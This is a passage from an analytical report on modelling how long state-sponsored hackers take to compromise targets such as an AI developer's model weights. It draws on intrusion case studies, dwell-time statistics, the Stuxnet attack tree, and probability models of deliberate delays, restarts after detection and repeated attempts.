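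Over longer periods, it is hard to say what counts as a first attempt. Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. That group was already studying how companies build login systems and where they keep the keys. If the connection is sound, some of the preparation for the 2023 intrusion may have happened 14 years earlier, against other targets.

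### An average of 393 days

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspected Chinese espionage campaign against American law firms, technology companies and other businesses. The intruders left behind a malicious program called BRICKSTORM. Investigators at Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant, found that the intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average.

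Most of what the investigators report looks like work, such as reading the email of selected people and downloading source code. Doug Bienstock, one of the investigators, said that the intruders take their time to understand the environment they are in and how it can further their goals (quoted in Assured, 2025). The 393-day average counts calendar days, including any on which no one was working, so it is only an upper limit on working time.

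Investigators found direct evidence of a planned delay in one copy of the program, which had a timer that kept it from making contact until a set date months ahead. The intruders installed this copy after the victim began its response, so they were apparently watching the investigation and meant to outlast it. An exponential distribution describes such a delay badly because it gives a 63% chance that the wait ends before its mean, whereas this wait could not end before the set date. However, this was a single sample, and the other intrusions may have involved no deliberate waiting.

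The 393-day figure may also be too low. In many cases the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs, so the evidence of their entry was gone. If investigators had to count from the earliest surviving trace, the actual stay was longer than the recorded one. The Board heard that the Storm-0558 intrusion may also have begun before its recorded start date of May 15, 2023, because Microsoft had based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. May 15 is 31 days before the State Department noticed anything.

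### Speed and working hours

State groups can also act quickly. According to Microsoft's logs, Storm-0558's first malicious activity came within days of the group setting up its infrastructure for the 2023 operation. The group then downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone before Microsoft cut off its access in June. Midnight Blizzard had stolen executives' email within at most ten weeks of the first known theft. The BRICKSTORM intruders, who had been inside networks for a year on average, adapted to one victim's investigation while it was under way.

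General figures on speed are less useful here because they mix states with criminals. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, which means exploitation came on average a week before the software's maker released a fix. The report gives this estimate while discussing espionage groups but does not limit it to them. Its median time of 22 seconds for one group to hand access to another covers only criminals.

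The time of day when attackers work is hard to interpret. Yoder and colleagues saw one type of BRICKSTORM activity mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9:00 to 18:00 in Beijing and, in summer, 21:00 to 6:00 in New York. Those hours fit a team working local office hours equally as well as one that prefers to work while American administrators are asleep. By contrast, CISA reports that Volt Typhoon may in some instances have avoided using stolen accounts outside the victim's working hours.

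The cases strain different assumptions of the timing models:

| Case | Interval on record | What the attacker was doing | Strength of the evidence | Assumption it strains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years of access | Waiting, and renewing access | High confidence that the group was preparing disruption | Each step starts when the last one ends |
| Storm-0558 before May 2023 | 20 to 25 months, if the theft was in 2021 | Storing the key, or researching its use | No specific evidence for 2021 | The clock has a known starting point |
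| Storm-0558 after June 24, 2023 | Almost no pause | Trying other routes | Microsoft saw the attempts | Countermeasures leave the attacker's behaviour alone |
| Midnight Blizzard | Six to ten weeks before detection, then attempts into 2024 | Working, with more effort after detection | Microsoft saw the attempts | Rates stay fixed during the attack |
| BRICKSTORM, all cases | 393 days on average | Mostly working, as far as investigators can tell | Entry dates often uncertain | Calendar time measures work |
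| BRICKSTORM, one sample | Months, until a set date | Waiting | Investigators found the date in the program | Delays are random |

### What dwell times measure

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. These are among the few regular statistics on how long state attackers stay in networks, so modellers may be inclined to take a step time from them.

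Dwell time runs from the moment the attacker has completed entry until someone notices, so it doesn't measure how long the attacker took to reach the goal. It leaves out the time spent getting in, and it may continue long after the attacker has reached the goal. An intruder who copies a file on day 2 and is discovered on day 122 has the same dwell time as one who needed all 122 days to find the file.

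Who ends the dwell time also depends on the kind of attacker. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the criminals told the victim about the intrusion themselves to demand a ransom, so the dwell time at least reflects their plan. Spies have no reason to announce themselves, so their dwell times mostly reflect how long the defender took to find them. North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies, had the same median dwell time as the espionage cases, 122 days, although their activities are quite different.

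Recorded dwell times can reveal very little about how long intruders planned to stay, as a simple model with invented figures shows. Suppose that defenders discover intruders at a constant rate, after 400 days on average, and never discover an intruder who has already left. If every intruder plans to stay for five years, the average recorded dwell time is 381 days. Doubling the planned stay to ten years raises that average only to 400 days, whereas halving the defenders' average discovery time to 200 days would lower it to about 200 days for either planned stay.

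The same model shows why recorded cases may make state attackers look more patient than they are. An intruder who plans to leave after 30 days has a 7% chance of discovery, and one who plans to stay for five years has a 99% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, the short stays make up only 7% of the recorded cases. In practice, intruders are sometimes discovered after they leave. In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators found the program in backup copies after the intruders had removed it. But a state team that takes what it wants within a week and leaves is still less likely to appear in a report than one that stays for years, so the published cases do not show that most state attackers are patient.

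The statistics are also biased in the other direction, because they include only intrusions found so far and so tend to omit the longest stays. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the attacks go back at least three years, based only on what investigators had uncovered in the previous four months. According to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*, companies may keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years. An intrusion that began in early 2025 and is found in 2027 will have a dwell time of about two years, so the campaign's average could rise even if the intruders have changed nothing.

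Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to long espionage operations and North Korean IT workers. Such a shift in the mix of cases would raise the median even if every group behaved as before.

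The 122-day median is not directly comparable with BRICKSTORM's 393 days, which is a mean. If stays are exponentially distributed, a median of 122 days corresponds to a mean of 176. On that assumption, the BRICKSTORM stays still look unusually long, but by a factor of about two rather than the three given by the raw figures.

### The Stuxnet tree

Arnold and colleagues applied their timing method to Stuxnet, malicious software that experts widely attribute to states. It attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities and became public in 2010. Arnold and colleagues' tree divides the attack into 14 basic steps. The software spreads through the business network, crosses to the separate network that controls the machinery, and then damages the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Each step has an exponential or Erlang duration, and the method produces a curve of the probability of success over 140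 days.

The mean durations of the 14 steps are assumptions, and they add up to 84 days. Three steps account for 75 of those days, with means of 15, 30 and 30 days. The other 11 take two days or less on average, and some take about an hour. The expected time for the whole attack is at most 84 days, because no combination of gates can make it take longer than doing every step in turn.

That is short for an operation of this kind, mainly because the tree starts timing when the software arrives at the site. By then somebody had already written the software for two types of industrial controller, and had presumably tested it. The tree has no step for this development work or for the decision to release the software. The tree can be used to estimate how long the attack takes once it is under way, but an owner who wanted the probability of damage by the end of next year would also need to know when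 the software will arrive.

The tree includes two very different waits. According to Arnold and colleagues, the software first waits until it can reach the control network, for instance when someone carries over an infected drive. A random duration is reasonable here because the attacker doesn't choose the day this happens. Later, the software gathers data for some time before it sends false signals to the machinery. Its designers at least partly chose how long this takes, yet the tree gives this step a random duration too.

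Arnold and colleagues then test which steps matter most. They double the rate of one step at a time, which halves its mean duration, and record how much the probability of success rises by three dates. (Their text describes doubling the expected duration instead, but that would have lowered the probabilities.) The largest effects are these:

| Step with doubled rate | After 20 days | After 40 days | After 60 days |
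|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of the control computer | +7.4% | +17.6% | +17.6% |
| Collecting data | +2.5% | +15.1% | +16.3% |
| Intercepting signals | +3.2% | +12.3% | +8.0% |
| Arrival at the site | +1.0% | +2.3% | +1.2% |

The recommendation that defenders give priority to the first three steps is sensible if the attacker faces a deadline of a few weeks. But the effects depend on the date. The gain from intercepting signals faster has already shrunk by day 60, because the attack would often have succeeded by then anyway. For an attacker with five years, as Volt Typhoon had at some victims, every entry in the table would be practically zero.

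The result for collecting data suggests that a defender who makes this step harder will delay the attack considerably, assuming that difficulty determines how long the step takes. If the designers had simply decided to record for a month, a modest increase in difficulty might use up some of their spare time without delaying the attack.

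## Can a fixed distribution represent an attacker who waits?

A fixed distribution can represent an attacker who waits for a date that the analyst knows, though phase-type stages are a clumsy way to do it. It cannot represent an attacker who is waiting for an event, because the distribution stays the same whether or not the event has happened.

### Work and chosen delay

The calendar time that a step takes is X = D + Y, where D is how long the attacker waits before starting and Y is how long the work then takes. A random duration suits Y, since nobody knows in advance how hard the target will turn out to be, but the attacker chooses D.

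Suppose an attacker already inside a network decides to do nothing for 300 days, and the theft then takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 20 days. The hazard rate of the whole step is zero for 300 days and then jumps to 5% per day. An exponential distribution can't represent this jump because its hazard rate is constant. The one with the same mean, 320 days, has a hazard rate of 0.31% per day. It gives a 61% chance that the theft is complete by day 300, before the attacker has begun it. It gives a 3.5% chance that the theft is completed in the next 30 days, while the true chance is 78%.

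### Waiting for a new model

In the worked example, entry takes 180 days on average, and the theft starts immediately and takes another 20. Suppose instead that the attacker wants a new model that the developer will finish on day 300. An attacker who gets in before then waits until day 300 to start the theft, while one who gets in later starts on entry.

| Chance of theft | Baseline attacker | Waiting attacker |
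|---|---|---|
| By day 300 | 79% | 0% |
| In the next 30 days | 3% | 64% |
| By day 365 | 85% | 82% |

The waiting attacker is inside by day 300 with probability 1 − e^(−300/180), or 81%, and then completes the theft within 30 days with probability 1 − e^(−30/20), or 78%. The probability of both is 63%. The chance that the attacker enters after day 300 but still finishes in time adds another 1.4 percentage points.

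The annual risk is nearly the same for both attackers, so a developer who looks only at that figure would hardly notice which one the model describes. But the baseline attacker has usually taken the old model, whereas the waiting attacker always takes the new one. A developer deciding when to tighten security also needs the monthly figures, and the baseline figure for the month after day 300 is too low by a factor of about 20.

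Adding the average delay to the tree as an extra step doesn't correct the baseline, because the delay depends on the time of entry. A team that gets in on day 50 waits 250 days, and one that gets in on day 290 waits 10. If E is the entry time, the delay is max(0, 300 − E), which averages 154 days. With a fixed delay of 154 days between entry and theft, the tree gives a 50% chance of theft by day 300, when the true chance is still zero.

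Ordinary gates can represent this correctly. An AND gate joins the attacker's entry to the completion of the new model, and a sequence gate puts the theft after both, so the time to compromise is max(E, 300) + Y. Completing the model is not an attacker action, but the AND gate only uses the time at which it happens.

### What extra stages can repair

The new leaf of that tree has to last exactly 300 days, but phase-type distributions can only approximate a fixed time, usually with an Erlang delay. *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation* (2026) shows for queues that an Erlang delay ranges from exponential, with one stage, to fixed, with infinitely many stages.

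Adding stages narrows the spread slowly, since k stages leave a relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1/√k. With 100 stages of three days each, the 300-day wait still has a standard deviation of 30 days, and the tree would give the waiting attacker about a 24% chance of theft by day 300. Reducing the standard deviation to three days would take 10,000 stages.

Aldous and Shepp proved that no phase-type distribution with n stages has a smaller relative spread than the Erlang (Battagliola and Peralta, *Optimization-Free Concentrated Matrix-Exponentials*, 2026). In the proof, according to *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge--Kutta methods* (2026), the variance is written as the expected sum of the squared changes in the mean remaining time along the chain's path. That mean has to fall from its starting value μ to zero. Apart from detours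 through states already visited, a chain with n unfinished states gets there in at most n jumps. If at most n numbers add up to μ, their squares add up to at least μ²/n. So the variance is at least μ²/n, and the Erlang reaches this minimum because all its jumps are equal.

Matrix-exponential distributions can have less relative spread than phase-type distributions of the same order. They keep the phase-type formula but allow matrices whose entries are not rates of movement between states. Battagliola and Peralta give an explicit family whose squared relative spread at order n shrinks roughly as (log n)³/n², compared with 1/n for the Erlang. Their family has less spread than the Erlang only from an order of about 7,260, although versions tuned by computer search achieve this at much lower orders. The analyst also can no longer interpret the model as an attack moving through stages.

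A simpler approach is to add fixed-delay events to the Markov chain alongside the exponential ones, as Korenčiak, Krčál and Řehák (2014) do in *Dealing with Zero Density Using Piecewise Phase-type Approximation*. They point out that phase-type fitting needs far too many states for any event that cannot happen before a certain time. In their test on the travel time of a network message, adding fixed delays cut the error to about a quarter of that of the best ordinary phase-type fit with the same 30 stages.

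A fixed-delay event continues to count down while the chain changes state, so a 300-day clock started on day 0 keeps running when the attacker enters. The model then needs only four unfinished states to represent the waiting attacker (outside or inside, before or after day 300), and the result is exact. This approach would suit the BRICKSTORM sample whose timer delayed it until a set date.

### A delay that ends when the attacker observes something

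The clock works because the analyst knows on day 0 when it will run out. Suppose instead that the new model will be ready on either day 200 or day 400, with equal probability, and that the attacker can tell when it is ready. An analyst who knows this can work out the correct distribution of the time to compromise, which gives a 27% chance of theft in the 30 days after day 200.

On day 200 the developer learns which of the two dates is real. If the model is ready, the chance of theft in the next 30 days is 55%. If the developer has postponed it, the chance is zero. The 27% average was correct on day 0, but by day 200 it is wrong in either case. Adding more stages would not help, because the distribution already had the right shape. It lacks a link between the event and the attacker's response.

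To supply that link, the analyst has to replace the delay with a strategy, which is a rule that specifies the attacker's action for each thing it may observe. Here the rule is "start when the new model is ready". A tree can represent this rule if it has a leaf for that event and the analyst updates the leaf when the developer's plans change.

The analyst also has to guess which event the attacker is waiting for. US agencies were concerned that Volt Typhoon would act in a political or military crisis, which no victim's schedule would show. An attacker may also have more than one rule. A team waiting for the new model might steal the old one immediately if the developer starts searching for intruders on day 250, because it would rather have the old weights than lose its access and get neither. The search would then bring the theft forward, and a delay chosen on day 0 can't account for that.

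### An attacker who is already inside

The worked example also assumes that the attacker is outside the network on day 0. If the attacker has pre-positioned access, the model has the wrong starting state, even if every rate in it is correct.

A Markov model can carry this possibility in its initial distribution, α, which the baseline sets to (1, 0), meaning certainly outside. If there is a 20% chance that the attacker is already inside and ready to begin the theft, α becomes (0.8, 0.2), and the probability of success by day t becomes

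0.8 · F(t) + 0.2 · (1 − e^(−t/20)).

The probability of success within 30 days rises from 7.6% to about 22%, and nearly three quarters of that 22% comes from cases where the attacker was inside from the start. The one-year probability rises only from 85% to 88%, because an attacker who starts outside has usually got in by then.

The repair needs no new states or rates. The sequence gate defined by Arnold and colleagues allows some probability that the first step takes no time, and its formula transfers that probability directly to the second step. An analyst who gives the entry step a 20% chance of taking no time gets exactly (0.8, 0.2).

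The 20% is much harder to justify. It is invented, and no published study seems to measure how often a state-level attacker is already inside the network of a given kind of company. Each percentage point added to it raises the 30-day figure by 0.7 points, so a 5% chance of an intruder gives 11%, and a 50% chance gives 43%.

A developer can search its network, but the value of a clean result depends on how often the search would have found an intruder. If the search finds half of all intruders, a clean result lowers the 20% to 11%. If it finds nine in ten, the figure falls to about 2%. Nobody can calculate this rate from past searches, because the intruders they missed are not in the records. Staged intrusions by hired testers provide some evidence, but the testers may be easier to find than a state team.

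The model's other figures also limit the choice of starting state. Suppose an attacker has been interested in the developer for years, takes 180 days on average to get in, stays without stealing anything, and starts again at the same pace whenever the defenders remove it. It is inside 45/(45 + 180), or 20%, of the time if its stays average 45 days, and 69% of the time if they average 393 days, as in BRICKSTORM. Starting an attacker outside with certainty makes sense only if the defenders have just removed it or it first took an interest on day 0.

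### Why waiting can pay

An attacker with working access gives up something by leaving it unused, since the defender may close it in the meantime. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, set out when the delay is worth that risk. They consider the owner of a "cyber resource", meaning some way to exploit a weakness in one target's computer system, who decides in each period (a year, say) whether to use it. The decision depends on these quantities:

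- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows the current stakes, but knows only the distribution of future ones.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner leaves it alone.
- The discount rate, w, is the present worth of a gain of 1 in the next period.
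- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use the resource, and G(T) is the average gain when that happens.

The value V of the resource then satisfies

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) · wPV.

The first term covers periods when the owner uses the resource, gains G(T) and keeps the resource with probability S. The second covers periods when the owner waits and keeps it with probability P. Solving for V gives

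V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with P = 0.8, S = 0.4 and w = 0.9. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses the resource in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average when it does. The numerator is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, the denominator is 0.28 + 4/6 × 0.36 = 0.52, and V is 5.77.

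| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the resource | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

The owner should therefore do nothing in years when the stakes are 1 or 2, but this is worth only 5% more than using the resource every year, and waiting for a 6 loses half the value. Waiting is more valuable when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 and everything else stays the same, the best threshold is 8, which is worth 24% more than using the resource every year. Axelrod and Iliev list low stealth and high persistence as the other reasons to wait.

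Their model treats the stakes in each period as independent of those before, which they admit is less suitable over short intervals. It also doesn't fit the AI developer in the example, whose new model raises the stakes on a known date. But the same trade-off works with two periods. Let G₀ be the worth of the current weights to the attacker and G₁ the worth of the new ones. Stealing now and trying again later yields G₀ + wSG₁ on average, and waiting yields wPG₁. So waiting is better if

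w(P − S) · G₁ > G₀.

If P, S and w keep the values above for the whole wait, the new model must be worth at least 2.8 times as much as the current one to justify waiting. If the attacker is certain to lose its access by stealing now (S = 0), 1.4 times is enough. An attacker that expects to remain unnoticed has little reason to wait, because it can probably steal both models.

How long an attacker waits also depends on the purpose of the intrusion. Recorded Future's *The 4th in the 5th* contrasts access planted for a future war, where very long stays are desirable, with economic espionage, where a quick return matters more. A state that wants model weights in order to catch up with a competitor may behave like the economic spy and take whatever is there.

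### Objections to the timing model

A commentary from the University of Kent found the concepts useful but objected that Axelrod and Iliev never give their variables values in the case studies, so the formula contributes nothing to the analysis there. The cases are also weak tests, because an explanation that infers the parameters from the timing can fit almost any timing. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Stuxnet's low persistence, good stealth and high stakes called for early use. To explain why Chinese spies act at moderate stakes, they suggest that the spies expected low persistence or high stealth.

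Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, make a more technical criticism. Axelrod and Iliev define the stakes vaguely, ignore what the attacker loses on discovery, and draw conclusions about timing from stakes that do not depend on time. Paulson and Griffin instead calculate the value of using a weapon at time τ, with a gain G(t) and a loss L(t), which is negative:

V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ_(t>τ) w^t (E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ))).

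If gains and losses are constant or shrink at a steady rate, the paper proves that the attacker should act either immediately or never. Its formula applies persistence only to the first gain, although a weapon that has stopped working by time τ can't produce later gains or losses either. Correcting this doesn't change the rule for constant gains and losses, because V(τ) then equals (wP)^τ · V(0), which is largest at τ = 0 if V(0) is positive. So the attacker has a reason to wait only if the gains might rise, and a new model provides that prospect.

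The paper also simulates gains that move up or down at random. With small steps, the best time to act was usually the last of ten periods, and with steps ten times as large, it was usually around the first. But the paper picks the best time in each run after the gains are known, which no real attacker can do.

In another model, a two-player game by Schramm, waiting lowers the chance of winning, so a player who means to attack should do so as soon as possible. The model assumes each player knows whether and when the other discovered the weakness. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) reviews Schramm's model and presents a game that drops this assumption, lets each player act repeatedly, and includes stockpiling a weakness among the actions. The best plan in this game can include a delay, such as releasing a fix and attacking two rounds later. Axelrod and Iliev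 acknowledge that their model leaves out the defender's choices, and Paulson and Griffin acknowledge the same about theirs.

### Describing the defender's uncertainty

A developer seldom knows what an attacker is waiting for, but a distribution can still summarise that ignorance. In the worked example of Axelrod and Iliev's model, a memoryless distribution is correct. The owner uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least 3, so as long as the resource lasts, the chance of a first use is 4/6 each year, however long the owner has already waited. For a defender who cannot observe the stakes, the wait follows a geometric distribution, the memoryless distribution for whole years. A constant hazard rate can therefore describe a patient, calculating attacker exactly. The same may hold for an attacker who is waiting for a political crisis, if the defender has no idea when one will come.

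A defender who knows more about the attacker should use that knowledge. Suppose the AI developer thinks the baseline attacker and the waiting attacker are equally likely. Averaging the two gives a 39% chance of theft by day 300 and a 34% chance in the 30 days after that. This distribution is a reasonable basis for planning on day 0 and, unlike the baseline, includes the high risk in those 30 days.

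It has to change as time passes, though. If the developer reaches day 300 and is sure that nobody has stolen anything, the waiting attacker is now the more likely of the two, with a probability of 82%. The chance of theft in the next 30 days is then 56%, up from the 34% estimated on day 0. Under the baseline alone, it would be only 15% after the same 300 quiet days. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against this mistake of judging their exposure by what they see while the stakes are low. The 56% depends on the developer being certain that no theft has happened. If the developer could have missed one, the quiet period is weaker evidence that the attacker is waiting.

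## What happens to the estimate when a detected attacker returns?

In every version of the worked example so far, the attacker works undisturbed until it has the weights. A developer that looks for intruders will sometimes find one and remove it, and the analyst then has to decide what the attacker does next. Modellers usually assume that the attacker gives up, starts again from the beginning, or retries the failed step at the same rate as before.

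### Starting over, with and without what was learned

Suppose the developer can discover an intruder only while the intruder is inside, and does so at a constant rate, after 10 days on average. Theft still takes 20 days on average. Each stay then ends in theft with probability (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/10) = 1/3, and lasts 6.7 days on average. If discovery ends the attack, only a third of attackers ever succeed.

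If the attacker starts again from the beginning, the mean time follows from an argument that Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, give for any random process that sometimes has to start over. Let T be the time an attempt would take without interruption, R the time at which discovery would interrupt it, and T_R the total time over all attempts. The attacker spends min(T, R) on the first attempt and, if R comes first, faces the same problem again:

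E[T_R] = E[min(T, R)] + P(R ≤ T) · E[T_R].

Solving for E[T_R] gives

E[T_R] = E[min(T, R)] / P(T < R).

In the example, an attempt lasts 180 + 6.7 days on average and succeeds one time in three, so the mean time to theft is 560 days.

A real team would probably remember something about the network from earlier attempts. If that knowledge lets it get back in after 45 days on average, the first attempt still averages 187 days, but each later one averages only 52. The team needs two later attempts on average, so the mean total time falls to 290 days. A team with a second point of access that the developer has missed can resume the theft at once.

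| After discovery, the attacker | Mean time to theft | Theft by day 365 | Theft within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives up | none, since most never succeed | 29% | 33% |
| starts again from the beginning | 560 days | 48% | 96% |
| gets back in within 45 days on average | 290 days | 71% | over 99% |
| continues from a second point of access | 200 days | 85% | over 99% |

The last row is identical to the original example, in which nobody looks for intruders. The theft time is memoryless, so an attacker who loses its progress and immediately tries again is no worse off. The same is true in a model where the attacker retries the failed step at the same rate. This amounts to assuming that the attacker never loses access, so discovery has no value to the defender.

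Other fields have names for these intermediate cases. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* (2015), which covers computing jobs that fail, lists "checkpointing", where a job restarts from its last saved point. In the security model of *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025), an attacker that fails falls back to an earlier stage or takes another path, but keeps its updated beliefs about the target.

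An example in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by keeping access. The attacker values success at time T at e^(−T), so later success is worth less. A safe route takes 2.5 units of time. The alternative is a breach that takes 1 unit and opens up 20 further steps, each of which takes 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of working. If the attacker has to breach only once, the best plan is worth 0.177. If every further step needs its own breach, the safe route is better, with a value of 0.082.

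### New luck or the same obstacle

Pal and Reuveni's formula requires each new attempt to be an independent copy of the last. *First passage under restart for discrete space and time* (2021), which derives a version for processes that move in steps, states explicitly that each restart erases the memory of the previous trial. This rules out an attacker who learns between attempts and, less obviously, a target that stays the same each time.

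Take the mixture from the discussion of measurements, in which half the targets take 30 days on average to compromise and half take 300. Without interruptions the mean is 165 days. Now let the defender force a restart at a constant rate r, once every 100 days on average. For a constant rate, the formula becomes

E[T_R] = (1 − T̃(r)) / (r · T̃(r)),

where T̃(r) = E[e^(−rT)] is the probability that an attempt finishes before the next restart. Here it is 0.51, and the mean comes out at 96 days. The defender seems to have helped the attacker by catching it.

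This happens because the formula draws a new target at every restart, so an attacker stuck on a hard target gets an even chance of an easy one. One developer's network does not switch between hard and easy when an attacker restarts. If the target stays fixed, the mean remains 165 days, because the time is memoryless for either type. Pal and Reuveni prove that rare restarts shorten the mean whenever the standard deviation of T is larger than its mean. Many heavy-tailed distributions have this property, so an analyst who replaces the exponential with one of them and adds independent restarts can wrongly conclude that detection speeds up the attack.

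*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three ways to handle a computer job interrupted by a failure. Under RESUME, the job continues where it stopped. Under REPLACE, the system drops the job and starts a different one of random length. Under RESTART, the system starts the same job over, and its length is unchanged.

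For an attacker who always gets straight back in, RESUME and REPLACE both give a mean theft time of 20 days, REPLACE for the reason explained above. Under RESTART, a theft that needs t uninterrupted days takes (e^(rt) − 1)/r days on average, where r is the daily rate of discovery. If discovery takes 10 days on average, a theft that needs 20 days takes a mean of 64, and one that needs 60 takes a mean of eleven years. If the analyst does not know t and gives it an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, the mean theft time under RESTART is infinite.

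Under RESTART the attacker still succeeds eventually, but the time to success has a very long tail. After 1,000 days, about 9% of attackers would still not have finished, whereas under REPLACE practically all would have. Asmussen and colleagues show that RESTART always produces a heavy tail if the job's length has no upper limit, so no finite number of phase-type stages can reproduce it. The analyst has to decide why the theft time is uncertain. REPLACE is right if the time varies by luck from one attempt to the next, while RESTART is closer if the time is a fixed but unknown property of the developer's network, at least for a task that the attacker cannot do in pieces.

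### Five attempts

The same question arises when an analyst counts attempts instead of days. Suppose an attacker makes five attempts, and the first has a 20% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Now suppose each attempt on a given target has the same chance p, but nobody knows p. The analyst describes it by a Beta(0.5, 2) distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 20%. It gives a 33% chance that p is below 5% and a 12% chance that it is above 50%. The probability that all five attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)⁵,

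(2/2.5) · (3/3.5) · (4/4.5) · (5/5.5) · (6/6.5) = 0.51,

so the chance of success is only 49%. The extra attempts do little against a hard target, and an easy one would probably have fallen early.

An attacker that learns might instead raise its chance of success by ten percentage points each time, from 20% on the first attempt to 60% on the fifth. All five attempts then fail with probability 0.8 · 0.7 · 0.6 · 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.067, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%.

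| Relation between attempts | Success within five attempts | Chance on the fifth attempt after four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 20% each | 67% | 20% |
| Same unknown difficulty | 49% | 8% |
| Learning, from 20% to 60% | 93% | 60% |

The learning attacker averages 40% per attempt, twice the others' average, which accounts for nearly all of its advantage. Independent attempts at a constant 40% would give a 92% chance of at least one success. A learner whose chances rise from 10% to 30% in equal steps averages 20% and has a 68% chance, about the same as independent attempts at a constant 20%. So when an attacker learns, an analyst who applies the rate from early attempts to later ones will be misled. Shared difficulty lowers the estimate even if the average is right.

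A defender who has removed the same group four times would want the last column. Those four failures are evidence of strong defences under shared difficulty, but of a well-practised attacker if the attacker learns. The gap persists over longer periods. After 20 attempts, the probability that the attacker has succeeded is 99% if attempts are independent and 71% under shared difficulty.

### What existing models allow

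Attack-defence trees, which add the defender's actions to an attack tree, differ in whether they let an attacker retry. *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, by Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, divides the tree into phases, and each action succeeds or fails within its phase. The attacker can base later choices on earlier outcomes, such as trying a different action after a failure, but cannot repeat the action that failed. A modeller could represent retries by adding copies of the action in later phases, each with its own chance of success.

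*Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jensen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) allows retries. A failed action takes time and money but changes nothing else, so the attacker can try again with the same probability of success. The attempts are therefore independent, as in the first row of the table. The defender chooses its measures before the attack and never responds to what the attacker does, which Jensen and colleagues consider more realistic than a defender who actively works against the attacker. The paper builds on *Modelling Attack-defense Trees Using Timed Automata* (2016), which also permits retries.

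*The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* (2016) models attackers and defenders whose skills and knowledge can grow as they learn from earlier steps. Jensen and colleagues object that its diagrams give up the simplicity of attack-defence trees. The extra parts would also need numerical estimates, and an analyst who lacks data on a step's success rate is unlikely to have data on how fast that rate improves.

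Tan and colleagues assume that an attacker's chance of passing a given control stays level or falls with each failure, and that the control locks the attacker out for good after a set number of failures. Their attacker is still fully adaptive, because it sees whether each attempt succeeds and can switch routes at any point. The "fully-adaptive" attacker in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such models, likewise changes the order of its attempts in response to earlier results. A falling chance fits shared difficulty well. With the Beta distribution above, the chance after k failures is 0.5/(2.5 + k), or 20%, 14%, 11%, 9% and 8% for the first five attempts, which satisfies Tan and colleagues' condition. Their condition rules out an attacker who gets better with practice.

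Da, Xu and Xu (2014), in *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems*, model the dependence between attacks directly. Infected neighbours attack a computer repeatedly, and an attack succeeds if its strength exceeds the computer's defences. The strength of the attacks and the time between them depend on how many neighbours are infected. Successive attacks are independent if that number is known, but if it is unknown, one strong attack makes another more likely, just as one failure makes another more likely when attempts share an unknown difficulty. Da and colleagues describe this as a degree of adaptiveness, though no attacker in their model changes its behaviour because an earlier attempt failed.

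### Attackers who never succeed

Most timing models, including Kumar and colleagues' model, assume that F(t) tends to 1, so every attacker eventually succeeds. This assumption hardly affects an estimate for a few weeks, but it dominates an estimate for several years.

An analyst can drop the assumption that the attacker eventually succeeds by assigning a probability q that the attacker never does. The probability of compromise by time t then becomes (1 − q) · F(t), where F(t) is the original estimate. With q = 30%, the one-year probability in the original worked example, where the developer does not look for intruders, falls from 85% to 60%, and the five-year probability falls from almost 100% to 70%. The mean time to compromise no longer exists because some attacks never finish, so the analyst has to report probabilities by date.

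The effect is largest after a quiet period. If the developer knows that nobody stole the weights in the first year, the chance of theft in the second year is 87% in the original example. With q = 30%, it is 22%, because by then there is a 74% chance that the attacker will never succeed.

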